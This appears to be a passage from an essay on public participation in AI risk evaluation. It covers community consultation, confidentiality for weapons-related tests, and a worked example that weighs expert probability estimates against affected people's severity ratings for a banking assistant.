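A developer with users in nearly every country can't partner with every community it affects, but it could work closely with a few that face different risks and then check whether their concerns apply elsewhere. In the workshops on cultural objects, for example, all three communities shared two concerns. This method will miss communities whose problems are unlike those of the chosen communities, so the developer would still need user reports to fill some of the gaps.

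Secrecy also makes it harder to consult the public about weapons-related tests. Confidentiality doesn't always rule out a public role. The FDA, for example, gives patient representatives confidential information after screening them for conflicts of interest. But a leaked method for making a pathogen could do far more harm than a leaked trade secret, so a developer has good reason to restrict such material to very few people.

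Most public representatives wouldn't need to see the full test. They could learn, for example, that a model raised novices' success at a safe laboratory task from 5% to 15%, and then discuss whether the safeguards justify a release. They would have to trust the experts' account of the result, so an independent specialist who has seen the full test should check that account for them.

### Public fears and expert blind spots

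Members of the public may demand a test for a vivid danger and overlook a more likely one. Experts can estimate the probability of a harm well but underrate how much it matters to the people who suffer it. It is therefore sensible for experts to estimate probabilities and for affected people to judge severity, a division close to the one Unger draws.

A hypothetical banking assistant could expose a customer's secrets or help a thief. Experts put the chance of exposure at 10% with a severity of 2, and the chance of theft at 5% with a severity of 5. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.2 for exposure and 0.25 for theft, so they would test for theft first. Customers who fear public shame more than losing money might rate the severity of exposure at 6, which would raise its score to 0.6 and put it first. But if customers also set the probabilities, and a news story convinced them that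 the chance of theft was 20%, theft would score 1.0 and rank first again on weak evidence.

Experts don't always give the best estimates of a risk's probability. Clinic staff may know more than a security specialist about how often colleagues share passwords, which affects the probability of an attack. Experts who work for a developer may also have a financial reason to understate a risk. For an engineered pandemic, even independent experts' probabilities are rough guesses. The public's guesses are no better, but the public can still decide how much of such a risk it will accept in return for the benefits of a new model.
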